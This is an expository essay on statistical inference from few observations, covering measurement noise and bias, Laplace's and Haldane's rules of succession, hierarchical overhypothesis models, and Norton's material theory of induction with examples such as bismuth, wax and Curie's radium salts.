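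The sample standard deviation, s, can be zero even when the quantity being measured varies. Student tested his theory by writing the heights of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffling them and dividing them into 750 samples of four. The variation was between men rather than from measurement noise, but the arithmetic is the same. The standard deviation of all the heights was about 2.5 inches, but they were recorded in one-inch groups, so all four men in a sample occasionally had the same recorded height. Someone who saw only those four cards might have concluded that men do not differ in height. A kitchen scale that shows whole grams can mislead in the same way. It may show 61 grams three times in a row while the true weight lies anywhere from 60.5 to 61.5 grams, and JCGM calculates that rounding alone adds an uncertainty of 0.29 grams.

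### Where a trustworthy σ comes from

A few readings cannot supply σ, so laboratories often get it from earlier runs. Student described how a laboratory could repeat one experiment many times, determine σ "once and for all", and use that value for later, shorter series. JCGM applies the same reasoning to a single reading. If someone has already measured how much an instrument's readings vary at about the same point on its scale, that figure can serve as σ for the new reading.

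The earlier run need not involve many readings of any single unit. A laboratory that measures everything twice can combine the differences d within its k pairs:

σ ≈ √(sum of d² / 2k)

Each pair gives little information about σ, but thirty pairs give as much as 31 readings of one object, and NIST says that σ can then be treated as known for many practical purposes. The peak-flow σ also came from many children with a few readings each. This pooling assumes that the noise is about the same for every unit. NIST recommends testing that assumption before combining the figures, but notes that detecting small differences in precision takes many measurements.

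Earlier runs can also give a σ that is too low. Student warned that pairs of experiments done one after the other nearly always underestimate it, because conditions drift slowly and neighbouring results share them. Ku notes that three measurements made within an hour usually agree better than three made on separate days, and that σ is usually much larger when many operators use several instruments. A chemist who wants to compare a result with another laboratory's therefore needs a σ that includes the differences between days, operators and instruments.

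We can sometimes get σ from theory instead of an earlier run. For a globe toss, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of water, so we know it is at most 0.5 without estimating it from the nine tosses.

When neither theory nor a long record is available, manufacturers' specifications, calibration certificates and experience with similar instruments can help estimate the noise. JCGM argues that judgement based on this knowledge can be as reliable as a calculation from a few readings, since the typical error of s is 76% with two readings and 52% with three. Metrologists still disagree about how to handle such small samples. Carobbi reports in *An informed type A evaluation of standard uncertainty* that a draft revision of the JCGM guide, circulated in 2014, was strongly criticised, partly because its formula could not be used with fewer than four readings. Laboratories often cannot take four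 readings when each test destroys the specimen.

Carobbi's solution is to average the old and new variances, weighting each by how much information lies behind it. In his example, a laboratory that tests electronic equipment for radio emissions has a record giving σ as 0.8 decibels, with the weight of ten earlier readings. Two new readings differ by 1.5 decibels, so their s is 1.06. The combined estimate is

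√((9 × 0.8² + 1 × 1.06²)/10) = 0.83 decibels

Carobbi prints 0.76, but his formula gives 0.83. Using 0.83, the 95% margin for the average of the two readings is 1.3 decibels, compared with 9.5 decibels from the two readings alone. A single new reading would have a margin of 1.8 decibels, with the noise estimated only from the record. Almost all the gain comes from the old data, so the laboratory has to make sure the old readings were taken under conditions like today's.

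### Errors that repetition does not reduce

Even when σ is known exactly, it describes only the errors that vary from one reading to the next. If a scale's zero is two grams too high, every reading is two grams too high, and so is the average. Ku calls the difference between the true value and the value the average approaches as readings accumulate the *bias*, and treats it as a constant.

An observer who does not know the size of the bias can still say how large it might be. Let b be the standard deviation of that uncertainty. JCGM adds it to the noise by squares, which for a simple offset gives a total uncertainty of

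√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose that σ is 1 gram and b is 2 grams. The total error is 2.2 grams after one reading and 2.0 after a hundred. A cook who looked only at the standard error would think the hundred readings had determined the egg's weight to a tenth of a gram. If the cook needs an accuracy of 1 gram, no number of readings on this scale will provide it, and (σ/δ)² gives the wrong answer. The readings do not reveal the offset, because a constant offset does not change their spread. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* cautions that a standard error is no evidence about the size of errors of observation.

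The usual remedy is calibration, in which the cook weighs an object of known weight and subtracts the error, though any uncertainty about the known weight remains. In a JCGM example, the certificate for a one-kilogram steel standard implies a standard deviation of 80 micrograms, which reweighing in the laboratory cannot reduce. JCGM also advises resetting an instrument's zero before every reading, if that is part of the procedure. The zero error then varies from reading to reading, so it becomes noise and averages out. If the cook only wants to know which of two eggs is heavier, subtracting one reading from the other cancels a constant offset.

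Yes-or-no tests can have constant errors too. Suppose half the errors of the 99% test come from contaminated specimens, which give the wrong result every time. Two results that agree then have a likelihood ratio of about 200 instead of 9,801. Further tests of the same specimen will not raise the ratio, because a contaminated specimen is as likely to give many wrong results as one. A fresh specimen would help unless the same source had contaminated it too.

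### How common is strong evidence?

In the online essay *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu argues that people meet enormous likelihood ratios every day. Someone once asked his name, and he said "Mark Xu". He generously puts the prior odds that a person has this name at 1 to 1,000,000, and he guesses that after hearing it the listener would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence said the same. The answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000, enough to double the odds 24 times. A test that is right 60% of the time would need about 207 results to provide equally strong evidence.

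The answer is strong evidence because people with other names hardly ever say their name is Mark Xu. The listener knows this from a lifetime of introductions, just as a laboratory knows σ from its records. The name's rarity is not enough by itself. One commenter on the essay would have been suspicious if Xu had called himself Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, because a joker is much more likely to pick a famous name than an obscure one.

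The strength of evidence also depends on what it is used to infer. *Weak evidence is common*, a follow-up to Xu's essay, gives the example of someone who answers "no" when asked whether they are evil. The answer is weak evidence about their character but fairly strong evidence that they speak English. The follow-up adds that strong evidence can turn up many times a day and still be far rarer than weak evidence.

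A more serious objection is that further evidence is rarely independent. If the listener hears Xu give the same name to a second person, treating that answer as independent would multiply the odds by another 20,000,000, to 400 million to 1. But the remaining doubt after the first answer was mostly that he might be using a false name or a nickname, and in either case he would probably repeat it, so the second answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Marcello Herreshoff, another commenter, makes the same point about documents. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, no inspection of licences can make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name. It is often easy to make a one-in-a-million possibility probable, but making it almost certain requires evidence that rules out the remaining explanations.

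Xu's example of successful traders fails for a different reason. He supposes that only the top 1% of traders make a profit, and says a likelihood ratio of 200, which "might be easy to get", would make someone 50% sure of being among them. By Bayes' rule a ratio of 99 would be enough, but Xu doesn't say what observation would supply either ratio. One reader suggested a year of excellent returns. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that markets stay in the same state for long periods, so a strategy that does well for a year is likely to be average in the next. According to Beri, studies of hedge funds have found that performance over five years is uncorrelated with performance in the following year. Xu answered that he had not said how large the returns would have to be or how long they would have to last.

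We can estimate from the size of the noise how long it takes to tell a skilled trader from an unskilled one. Suppose that a skilled trader beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, an unskilled trader matches it, and luck gives each trader's yearly results a standard deviation of 15 points. Each year then adds an expected 5²/(2 × 15²), or 0.056, to the log likelihood ratio, so it would take about 83 independent years to reach a likelihood ratio of 99. If luck persists from one year to the next, as Beri suggests, it would take longer.

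## How belief in uniformity turns one case into a general conclusion

A chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound and does not know whether it dissolves in water. One small sample dissolves. In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968) pointed out that the chemist will immediately infer that every sample of the compound is soluble, and that we feel strongly that the inference is justified. The test has very little noise, but it shows only that this sample dissolves, and the oldest formula for generalizing from it supports a surprisingly weak conclusion.

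### Laplace's rule

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a property that an unknown proportion p of cases have. He used the flat prior of the globe example. If the first n cases all have the property, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1), and its mean is the probability that the next case will have it too:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's *rule of succession* gives a probability of 2/3 that a second sample will dissolve after the first has. After n samples have dissolved without a failure, the probability that the next z will all dissolve is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). After one success, the chance that the next hundred will all dissolve is therefore 2/102, or about 2%, and for an unlimited number of samples it is zero. However many samples have dissolved in a row, the rule gives only an even chance that a further run, one sample longer, will contain no failure.

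In 1918, the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out that if someone has examined m members of a population of N and all of them have a property, the probability that all N have it is (m + 1)/(N + 1). This probability stays small until much of the population has been examined. Etz and Wagenmakers (2017), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, quote the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who called the result preposterous and complained that it would mean nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples.

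In 1847 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who did much to spread Laplace's work, calculated that if 100 cases have agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. He admitted that this was contrary to all our notions, but he defended the arithmetic. The rule he used is for someone who knows only the run of cases, so its probabilities are "merely minima", which other knowledge can raise. In particular, people have learned from long experience that uniform laws govern phenomena. De Morgan held that this belief makes the first instance of something new as persuasive as many instances would be without it.

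Laplace said something similar about his most ridiculed example. He calculated from five thousand years of sunrises that the odds of the sun rising the next day were 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

One can also accept Laplace's answer and reject the chemist's. De Morgan himself had done so in 1838, when he wrote that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future will match the past for ever. Zabell replies that an analyst who uses the flat prior has assumed from the start that there are exceptions, because that prior spreads the probability evenly over all values of p and so gives the single value p = 1 no probability. In Broad's version, the numbers from 0 to N are equally probable, so "all" and "none"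 get 1/(N + 1) each. If the jar holds a thousand pinches of powder, the chemist would have to begin with a probability of 2/1,001, or 0.2%, that they all behave alike, which few chemists would accept as a description of what they believe.

### Giving a general law its own probability

Between 1919 and 1923 Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed to remedy this by giving a general law its own prior probability, which does not shrink as the population grows. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a concrete rule of this kind in 1932. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) presents it in its simplest form. Suppose the law "every sample dissolves" has a prior probability of one half, and that if the law is false, all values of p are equally probable.

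If the law is true, a run of n successes is certain. If it is false, the probability of the run is the average of pⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1, and the probability of the law rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same number as in Laplace's rule, but it is now the probability that there are no exceptions at all. The next sample will dissolve if the law is true, and may well dissolve even if it is false, so its probability is

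(n + 1)/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1 − 1/(n + 2)²

After one success, Haldane's rule gives a probability of 8/9 that the next case will succeed, and Laplace's gives 2/3. After three successes, the probabilities are 24/25 and 4/5. The difference is greater for predictions about more cases. After ten successes, the probability that the next eleven cases will all succeed is 23/24 by Haldane's rule and 1/2 by Laplace's.

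If the prior probability of the law is k instead of one half, the posterior is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, however small k is. Haldane's printed formula for the probability of an exception in the next case mistakenly has 1 in place of 1 − k, which would make an exception possible even if the law were certain. Wagenmakers and colleagues correct the formula to (1 − k)/((n + 2)(nk + 1)).

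Haldane's set-up includes only one law, that every sample dissolves. A chemist with an unlabelled jar has as much reason to consider the opposite law, that no sample dissolves. Jeffreys added it in 1933 and gave "all", "none" and "some but not all" a probability of one third each. One dissolved sample eliminates "none" and leaves the other two with equal priors, as in Haldane's version. The two versions agree from then on, and after one dissolved sample both give a probability of 2/3 that all samples dissolve and 8/9 that the next one will.

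Haldane's and Jeffreys's versions reach the 2/3 differently, though. In Haldane's, the sample raises the probability that the jar's contents are all alike in this respect from 1/2 to 2/3. In Jeffreys's, the chemist was already two-thirds sure of this before opening the jar, and the test leaves that confidence unchanged, showing only which way the contents are alike.

### What the first case settles

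The same thing happens however confident the chemist is at first. Let u be the prior probability that the compound is a uniform kind, so that either all samples dissolve or none do. Suppose the chemist splits u evenly between these two possibilities, spreads the remaining 1 − u evenly over the mixed proportions, and then sees one sample dissolve.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability that the sample dissolves | Prior × probability |
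|---|---|---|---|
| All dissolve | u/2 | 1 | u/2 |
| None dissolve | u/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Some dissolve | 1 − u | 1/2 | (1 − u)/2 |

The last column adds up to 1/2. Dividing each entry by this total gives a posterior probability of u for "all" and 1 − u for "some". If the chemist was 99% sure that the samples were alike, the probability that they all dissolve is 99% after one test, compared with 10% if the chemist was only 10% sure.

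After n samples have all dissolved, the mixed proportions have predicted the run with an average probability of 1/(n + 1), so the odds in favour of "all" are

u/(1 − u) × (n + 1)/2

When n is 1, the last factor is 1, so the odds are u/(1 − u). Wagenmakers and colleagues derive the case where u is one half, which gives odds of (n + 1)/2.

| Prior probability u that the kind is uniform | "All" after 1 case | After 3 cases | After 10 cases | After 100 cases |
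|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

Someone who starts with u at 50% needs 197 agreeing cases to reach 99% confidence, while the most confident chemist in the table reaches it after one. This quantifies De Morgan's remark that belief in uniform laws makes one instance worth many. Broad's discouraging result also fits the formula. His prior gave "all" and "none" a combined probability of 2/(N + 1), which is also the probability of "all" after one positive case.

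The first case cannot change u because there is no earlier sample to compare it with. Richard Price, who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication in the 1760s, recognized this without using the formula. He argued that the first experiment on any natural object shows one thing that can happen, but gives no reason to think that nature is regular in that instance. Some uniformity appears only when the same result follows again. Wagenmakers and colleagues trace a similar thought to the second-century physician Galen, who wrote that someone who has seen a thing once cannot tell whether it happens always, usually, half the time or rarely. Price and Galen were describing an observer with no prior opinion about uniformity, whereas the chemist has one and can therefore draw a conclusion about the jar from the first sample.

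The probability of "all" exactly equals u because of the even split. The first result leaves confidence in uniformity unchanged only if it was equally probable whether the kind is uniform or mixed. Suppose the chemist is 90% sure that the samples are alike, but thinks that only one uniform compound in ten dissolves. If the mixed proportions still average one half, a sample is less likely to dissolve if the samples are alike than if they are mixed, so seeing one dissolve lowers the probability that they are alike from 90% to 64%.

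The second case is stronger evidence of uniformity when there are more possible answers. Suppose a bag may hold marbles of ten colours, and the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that they are all the same colour. Drawing a red marble first doesn't change that probability. If the bag is uniform, the second marble must also be red. If it is mixed, and all mixtures of the ten colours are equally probable, the chance of a second red is 2/11. A second red marble therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5.5 in favour of uniformity and raises the probability of an all-red bag to 85%. With only two possible colours, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%.

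A single correctly observed exception refutes both "all" and "none", whatever the value of u. A weaker generalisation can survive. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers developed systems in which "only these two types exist" still has some probability after observers find a second type.

### All, or nearly all

The flat prior over mixed proportions makes the alternative to the law too easy to rule out, because it treats a jar in which 10% of the samples dissolve as being as probable as one in which 99% do. The realistic alternative to a law is often a rule with rare exceptions. Wagenmakers and colleagues allow for this by giving p a Beta(c, 1) prior if the law is false. This prior has a mean of c/(c + 1) and lowers the likelihood ratio for the law after n successes from n + 1 to n/c + 1.

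If c is 99, cases succeed 99% of the time on average even when the law is false. Ten successes in a row then raise the probability of the law from 50% to just 52%, compared with 92% using the flat prior. The next case is still 99.6% likely to succeed. A few cases can therefore justify great confidence about the next one while leaving open whether there are any exceptions.

One of Haldane's own examples shows the danger of assuming uniformity. In a paper submitted in November 1931, he said there were good but inconclusive reasons to believe that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, and that very large samples contained none. Within two months, the chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues published their discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that has an atomic weight of about 2.01 and makes up roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400. Haldane's generalisation was false, but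 predictions about the next atom based on it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

These calculations also treat the observed cases as a random draw from the whole kind. Broad recognised that this is questionable even for ravens, since people mostly see the ravens that live near them, and any exceptions, like Mill's grey crow, may live elsewhere.

### A prior for complete ignorance

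Jaynes did not give the law a separate probability. He looked instead for a prior that would express complete ignorance of p, and hoped that it would also explain the chemist's inference. He imagined a large population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about the probability of success. Everyone then receives the same new piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. If the population is in total confusion, Jaynes argued, the spread of beliefs should be the same after the evidence as before. Only one shape of curve has this property:

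1/(p(1 − p))

The curve rises steeply near 0 and 1. Statisticians often call it Haldane's prior, although Etz and Wagenmakers found that Jeffreys had published it first, in 1931. Once the data include at least one success and one failure, the posterior is a valid probability distribution, and its mean is the observed proportion. For six waters in nine tosses of the globe, that mean is 0.67, compared with 0.64 under the flat prior.

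The method fails after a unanimous result because we cannot divide by the total area under the curve to get probabilities. That area is infinite to begin with, and it is still infinite near p = 1 after one sample dissolves. Jaynes acknowledged this, but he thought the enormous weight near 1 explained the chemist's confidence.

We can get an answer by cutting the curve off just short of 1, but the answer depends on where we cut. After one success, the probability that more than 99% of samples dissolve is 67% if we cut at one millionth below 1, and 83% if we cut at one trillionth below 1. The probability approaches 100% as the cut moves closer to 1, and neither the sample nor Jaynes's argument determines where to cut. In the limit, one sample settles the whole jar, as it would if u = 1, so a prior designed to express ignorance amounts to near-certainty that the samples are alike.

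Jaynes pointed out that the flat prior is exactly what his own prior becomes after one success and one failure, so it suits someone who already knows that both results are possible. People who toss a globe know that it has both water and land, but the chemist doubts that the jar contains both soluble and insoluble samples.

### Learning that a kind is uniform

If the first case of a kind cannot provide confidence that the kind is uniform, experience with other kinds may. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds only black marbles in some and only white marbles in the others. A single black marble from a new bag then supports the conclusion that all the marbles in that bag are black. Goodman called the belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*, because it determines which hypotheses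 about a particular bag are worth considering.

The simplest way to put a number on this is to treat each bag as a single case. If twenty bags have each turned out to be uniform, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 21/22, or 95%, that the next one will be, and this is u for the new bag. If black and white are equally common, drawing one black marble then makes it 95% probable that all the marbles in that bag are black. Haldane's rule, applied to the bags, would raise that probability to 99.8%. Most of the evidence for the conclusion comes from the twenty earlier bags rather than the one marble.

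Usually nobody has emptied the earlier bags. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how to learn from partial draws. A *hierarchical* model estimates the contents of each bag and, at the same time, how bags in general vary. For marbles of two colours, the proportion of black ones in each bag comes from a Beta distribution

Beta(αβ, α(1 − β))

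Here β is the average proportion of black marbles across the stack, and α describes how mixed the individual bags are. When α is small, nearly every bag is almost entirely black or almost entirely white. When α is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the whole stack. For given values of α and β, the probability that a second marble is black after a first black one is

(αβ + 1)/(α + 1)

| α, with β = 0.5 | Typical bag | Probability that the second marble is black |
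|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost all one colour | 0.95 |
| 2 | Any mixture equally probable | 0.67 |
| 100 | Close to half black, half white | 0.505 |

The middle row is the flat prior, so it reproduces Laplace's 2/3. In the top row, one marble makes it nearly certain that the next will match, while in the bottom row it gives almost no information about the next. The model has no separate probability for bags that are exactly uniform, so the probability that an unlimited bag has no exceptions is still zero. For long finite runs, though, the model can give a much higher probability of no exceptions than Laplace's rule does. If α is 0.1, the chance that the next hundred marbles will all match the first is 78%, compared with 2% in the middle row.

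The model learns α and β from the draws. Kemp and colleagues tested it on invented tribes, following an experiment in which Nisbett and colleagues asked students to generalise about discoveries on an island. The model was given data on twenty members of each of twenty tribes. All members of a tribe had the same skin colour, which was brown in half the tribes and white in the other half. After the model was given one brown member of a new tribe, its average estimate of the proportion of brown members in that tribe was 99%. A version with α and β fixed in advance gave 75%, because data on the first twenty tribes could not change its estimate for a new one.

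Obesity varied within the tribes, at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, so the model needed many observations before it predicted that most members of the new tribe were obese. A Beta distribution with the same average and spread as these rates has an α of 14. At that value, observing one obese person raises the expected rate in the new tribe only from 25% to 30%.

The students had reasoned in a similar way. For skin colour, 31 of the 46 students justified their estimates by saying that tribes are uniform in this respect, and on average they expected 98% of the tribe to match. The eight who mentioned variation expected 80%. For obesity, the 31 students who cited variation gave an average estimate of 53%, and the five who cited uniformity gave 79%. For both properties, the students who believed in uniformity generalised further.

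### Which earlier cases teach uniformity

What can be learned from the observations depends heavily on how they are spread across the bags. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles, drawn from bags that each held a single colour. The model became most confident that bags in general are uniform when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. It learned nothing about uniformity from one marble from each of 64 bags, for the reason Price gave. When all the marbles came from two bags, it was confident about those two but could infer little about others.

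With β held at 0.5, the 32 matching pairs favour α = 0.1 over α = 2 by nearly 100,000 to 1. The two large samples favour it by about 180 to 1, and the 64 single marbles favour neither value. Four matching marbles from each of 16 bags would be stronger evidence than the pairs, at about 580,000 to 1. Pairs are better for distinguishing almost perfectly uniform bags from bags that are merely close to uniform.

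Young children seem to learn overhypotheses from similarly sparse evidence. In a 2002 experiment by Linda Smith and others, described by Kemp and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with two objects from each of four invented categories. The objects in each category shared a name and a shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenters then showed the children an object from a new category and asked which of three others belonged with it. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% of the time in a repetition; guessing would give 33%. Without the training, 19-month-olds do not normally generalise in this way.

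The model reproduces this preference but does not explain every result in the experiment. Children who had the same training without the names failed to extend the lesson to new categories. The model predicts that they would have succeeded if they understood which objects belonged together, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that they may not have understood this.

An overhypothesis can also cover values that nobody has seen. If the observer has learned that each bag is uniform in colour, one green marble from a new bag suggests that the rest are green, even if all earlier bags were black or white. Someone who had learned only that each bag is either all black or all white would not know what colour to expect for the rest. A child who knows that animals of one species make the same sound needs to hear only one horse neigh to conclude that other horses neigh too.

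Learning of this kind still requires assumptions, as Kemp and colleagues accept. They had to choose a prior for α itself, with an average of 1, though they report that the general pattern of their results changes little with that choice. The model must also assume that the new bag belongs with the old ones. In a second version, Kemp and colleagues let the model sort categories into groups, each with its own α for every property. From two examples of each of four categories, it separated solid objects, which were alike in shape, from substances, which were alike in material. The chemist must also decide which group the jar belongs to. Past experience makes u high if the jar belongs with pure compounds, but if it belongs with blended powders, one soluble pinch may be weak evidence that the next will dissolve.

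## Finding grounds for the belief that a kind is uniform

If a chemist is 99% sure that all samples of a compound behave alike, one sample can support a conclusion about all of them with the same confidence. That conclusion is justified only if the chemist has good reason to be 99% sure. The reason can come from experience with similar kinds, like Goodman's emptied bags of marbles, or from knowing what makes the members of a kind alike.

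### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two arguments of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemistry texts routinely report the melting points of elements from a few samples, but the conclusion about wax is false because "wax" names many different mixtures. Beeswax melts at about 63°C and carnauba wax at over 80°C.

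Norton argues that the first argument is supported by the fact that samples of one element generally have the same physical properties. Nothing similar is true of wax. He holds that every good inductive inference rests on some fact about its own subject matter, and calls this the *material theory of induction*. He rejects *formal* theories, which are attempts to find a rule that works for every subject, the way multiplication works for both eggs and acrobats.

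A defender of the formal rule could restrict it to uniform classes. Norton replies that unless "uniform" refers to particular facts about things like bismuth and wax, it just means "a class for which the rule works". Defining a uniform kind as one whose members all share the same value avoids this circularity, but it does not help anyone recognise such a kind from a single member. A general principle that nature is uniform does not help either, because nature is uniform only in some respects. Samples of bismuth share a melting point but not a shape or a location.

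The choice of words raises the same difficulty. Goodman invented "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a purely formal rule supports "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine answered that green things form a natural kind and grue things do not. Norton agrees that the two differ, but says that we learn which kinds are natural from our current scientific theories, so the answer again depends on facts.

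The supporting facts usually have exceptions. Sulfur is an element, but it melts at about 113°C in one crystal form and about 119°C in another. The conclusion about bismuth is therefore very probable rather than certain.

Before chemists of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries learned to distinguish elements and compounds from mixtures, it was hard to know which properties every sample of a substance would share. Afterwards, anyone who had identified a substance as an element could generalise from one sample far more safely, although the form of the argument had not changed. Norton concludes that we can make a generalisation safer by investigating the fact it relies on. For example, someone with an unknown block of wax may learn more from finding out what it contains than from melting another piece.

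McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, accepts most of Norton's criticisms of universal rules but says the preoccupation with such rules is recent. According to McCaskey, material theories prevailed in antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-1800s. In 1826 the Oxford logician Richard Whately proposed treating an induction as a deduction with the unstated premise that what is true of the observed cases is true of all. Mill adopted the proposal, even though his own question about crows and chemicals shows how often that premise is false.

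### The crystals of radium salts

Norton's fullest example, in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (2020), comes from Marie Curie's doctoral thesis of 1903. Norton reports that Curie's team processed several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. The radium chloride was mixed with far more barium chloride, and separating them took several thousand crystallisations. Curie's 94-page thesis has only a few sentences on the form of the crystals, which say that radium chloride crystals looked exactly like barium chloride crystals. By 1913 the physicist Ernest Rutherford was stating as a general fact that radium salts crystallise in the same form as the corresponding barium salts.

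A generalisation like this depends on describing the crystals in the right way. Common salt normally forms cubes, but it can form octahedra if urea is present, so "all salt crystals are cubes" is false however many cubes someone has seen. Crystallographers sort crystals into seven systems by the lengths and angles of their axes. Cubes and octahedra both belong to the cubic system, so one salt crystal is a good guide to the system of the others. Crystallographers took a long time to find a description that generalised so well, and many had doubted that one existed.

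In the late eighteenth century, the French mineralogist René Just Haüy proposed that each crystalline substance is built from tiny blocks of a single shape. If he had been right, one good crystal would have been enough to determine with certainty the crystal system of every sample of that substance. But some substances have more than one crystal form, a property called *polymorphism*. Carbon can be graphite or diamond, and titanium oxide occurs as three different minerals. By Curie's time, chemists could say only that each substance *generally* has one characteristic form.

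Curie avoided much of this risk by comparing radium with barium. Chemists already knew that chemically similar elements tend to form similar crystals, and radium closely resembles barium. If radium chloride had a second crystal form, barium chloride would probably have a matching one, so it would still be true that the two salts crystallise alike. When a new kind closely resembles a familiar one, a few observations can therefore give stronger support to the claim that the two match than to a claim about the new kind alone.

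McCaskey thinks Norton gives Haüy's principle too much importance. Curie had spent years crystallising radium and barium chloride side by side, and crystallography was her husband's specialty. This supports Norton's view that her inference rested mostly on background knowledge, but it makes the case a poorer example of generalising from a very small sample.

Norton also describes a kind that seemed to vary but turned out to be two kinds. Haüy found that the crystal angles of a mineral called heavy spar differed by three and a half degrees between samples from Sicily and samples from Derbyshire, which his theory did not allow. The Sicilian mineral was barium sulphate and the Derbyshire one strontium sulphate. Splitting the kind was legitimate because chemists can distinguish barium from strontium without measuring any crystals. If chemists had called every odd sample a new substance just because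 it was odd, no observation could have counted against the rule, and the rule would have been useless for predicting the next sample.

### Do the supporting facts need support?

The belief that elements are uniform is itself a generalisation from observed cases, and Norton (2009) accepts in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* that it needs support. He explains that samples of an element agree because they consist of atoms of the same type arranged in the same way. Chemists and physicists learned this from other observations, interpreted with the help of other facts. By contrast, defending a universal rule of induction by saying that it has worked so far relies on that same rule.

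The philosophers John Worrall and Thomas Kelly objected that such a chain of facts must start somewhere. Kelly imagines a person who has made observations but has not yet generalised from any of them. This person knows no general fact that could support a first generalisation, and so could never make one. Norton replies that probably no one was ever in this position. Our distant ancestors would have held beliefs based on hunches, hearsay and memory long before anyone separated these from inference. He later also denied that a belief can draw support only from beliefs closer to observation.

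Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, finds two theories in the 2003 paper. In the first, a fact supports an inference even if nobody knows the fact, while in the second, the person making the inference must know it. Kelly had argued that the first theory is too easy, because a defender of a universal rule could also say that the rule is justified whenever it happens to work in the actual world. Skeels concludes that neither theory solves Hume's problem.

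In a note dated March 2020, Norton wrote that the facts determine whether an inference is good, but that we can know it is good only if we are assured of those facts. Anyone deciding what to conclude from a few observations needs that assurance, because a person who wrongly believes that a block of wax is a pure compound will feel as confident as the chemist with the bismuth.

Hume's problem remains open, but it applies equally to the conclusions about bismuth and wax, so it gives no reason to trust both to the same degree. Norton's explanation of the difference between them does not depend on solving it.

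In 2015 the philosopher Richard Dawid raised a different objection, using one of Norton's own thought experiments. A tiny mass sits on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow it to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment in any direction, and they give no probabilities for these outcomes. Suppose that in trial after trial the mass slides off after exactly 16.8 seconds. It seems reasonable to expect the same next time, yet no known fact about the dome supports that expectation. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) reports Norton's answer. If the results make us doubt that the theory of the dome is complete, a better theory will supply the missing fact. If we remain certain that it is complete, we have no good reason to expect the pattern to continue.

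Peden thinks a fact about combinations can support the prediction. Most of the possible large samples from a population closely resemble it, whatever the population contains. He therefore increases the number of trials from the 100 in Dawid's example to 20,000. The argument doesn't help with a single observation. If half the pieces in a jar dissolve and half do not, no sample of one can match the jar's proportions. A very long run may provide its own evidence of regularity, but with one or two cases the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

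### Can a prior express the same knowledge?

A Bayesian can put everything Norton says about elements into the prior. Someone who knows that bismuth is an element gives a high prior probability to the hypothesis that all its samples melt at the same temperature, and someone who knows that wax is a mixture gives a low one to the same hypothesis about wax. Norton grants that we can restate Curie's inference this way, but says that doing so adds only an "illusion of quantitative precision".

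One of his complaints is that nobody knows the probabilities involved. Suppose that n samples of a salt all have the same crystal form, and let q be the probability that a sample would have this form if some other samples of the salt did not. If the samples are independent, they multiply the odds that all samples of the salt have the form by 1/qⁿ. With enough samples this factor becomes enormous for any q below 1, but Curie was confident after only a few. If the prior odds are even, three samples raise the probability that all have the form to 89% when q is 0.5 and to 99.9% when q is 0.1, and nobody can tell from the samples which value of q is right.

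Norton also argues that any prior for a universal law is either too sceptical or too credulous. If the prior is zero, no evidence can raise it. If it is above zero, a long enough run of agreeing cases will make the next case almost certain to agree, and this applies to "all radium chloride is in Paris" as much as to a claim about crystals. But the two claims need not start with the same prior. If the claim about Paris has a prior of one in a million, and every proportion of radium chloride in Paris is equally probable if the claim is false, then it would take about a million agreeing samples to bring the claim to even odds. A single sample in London would refute it. Norton could fairly reply that we give the claim a low prior because we know that people can move chemicals between cities.

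He thinks the most serious problem with the calculation is that it starts only after someone has decided to record the crystal system rather than the exact shape, and Bayes' rule does not determine that choice.

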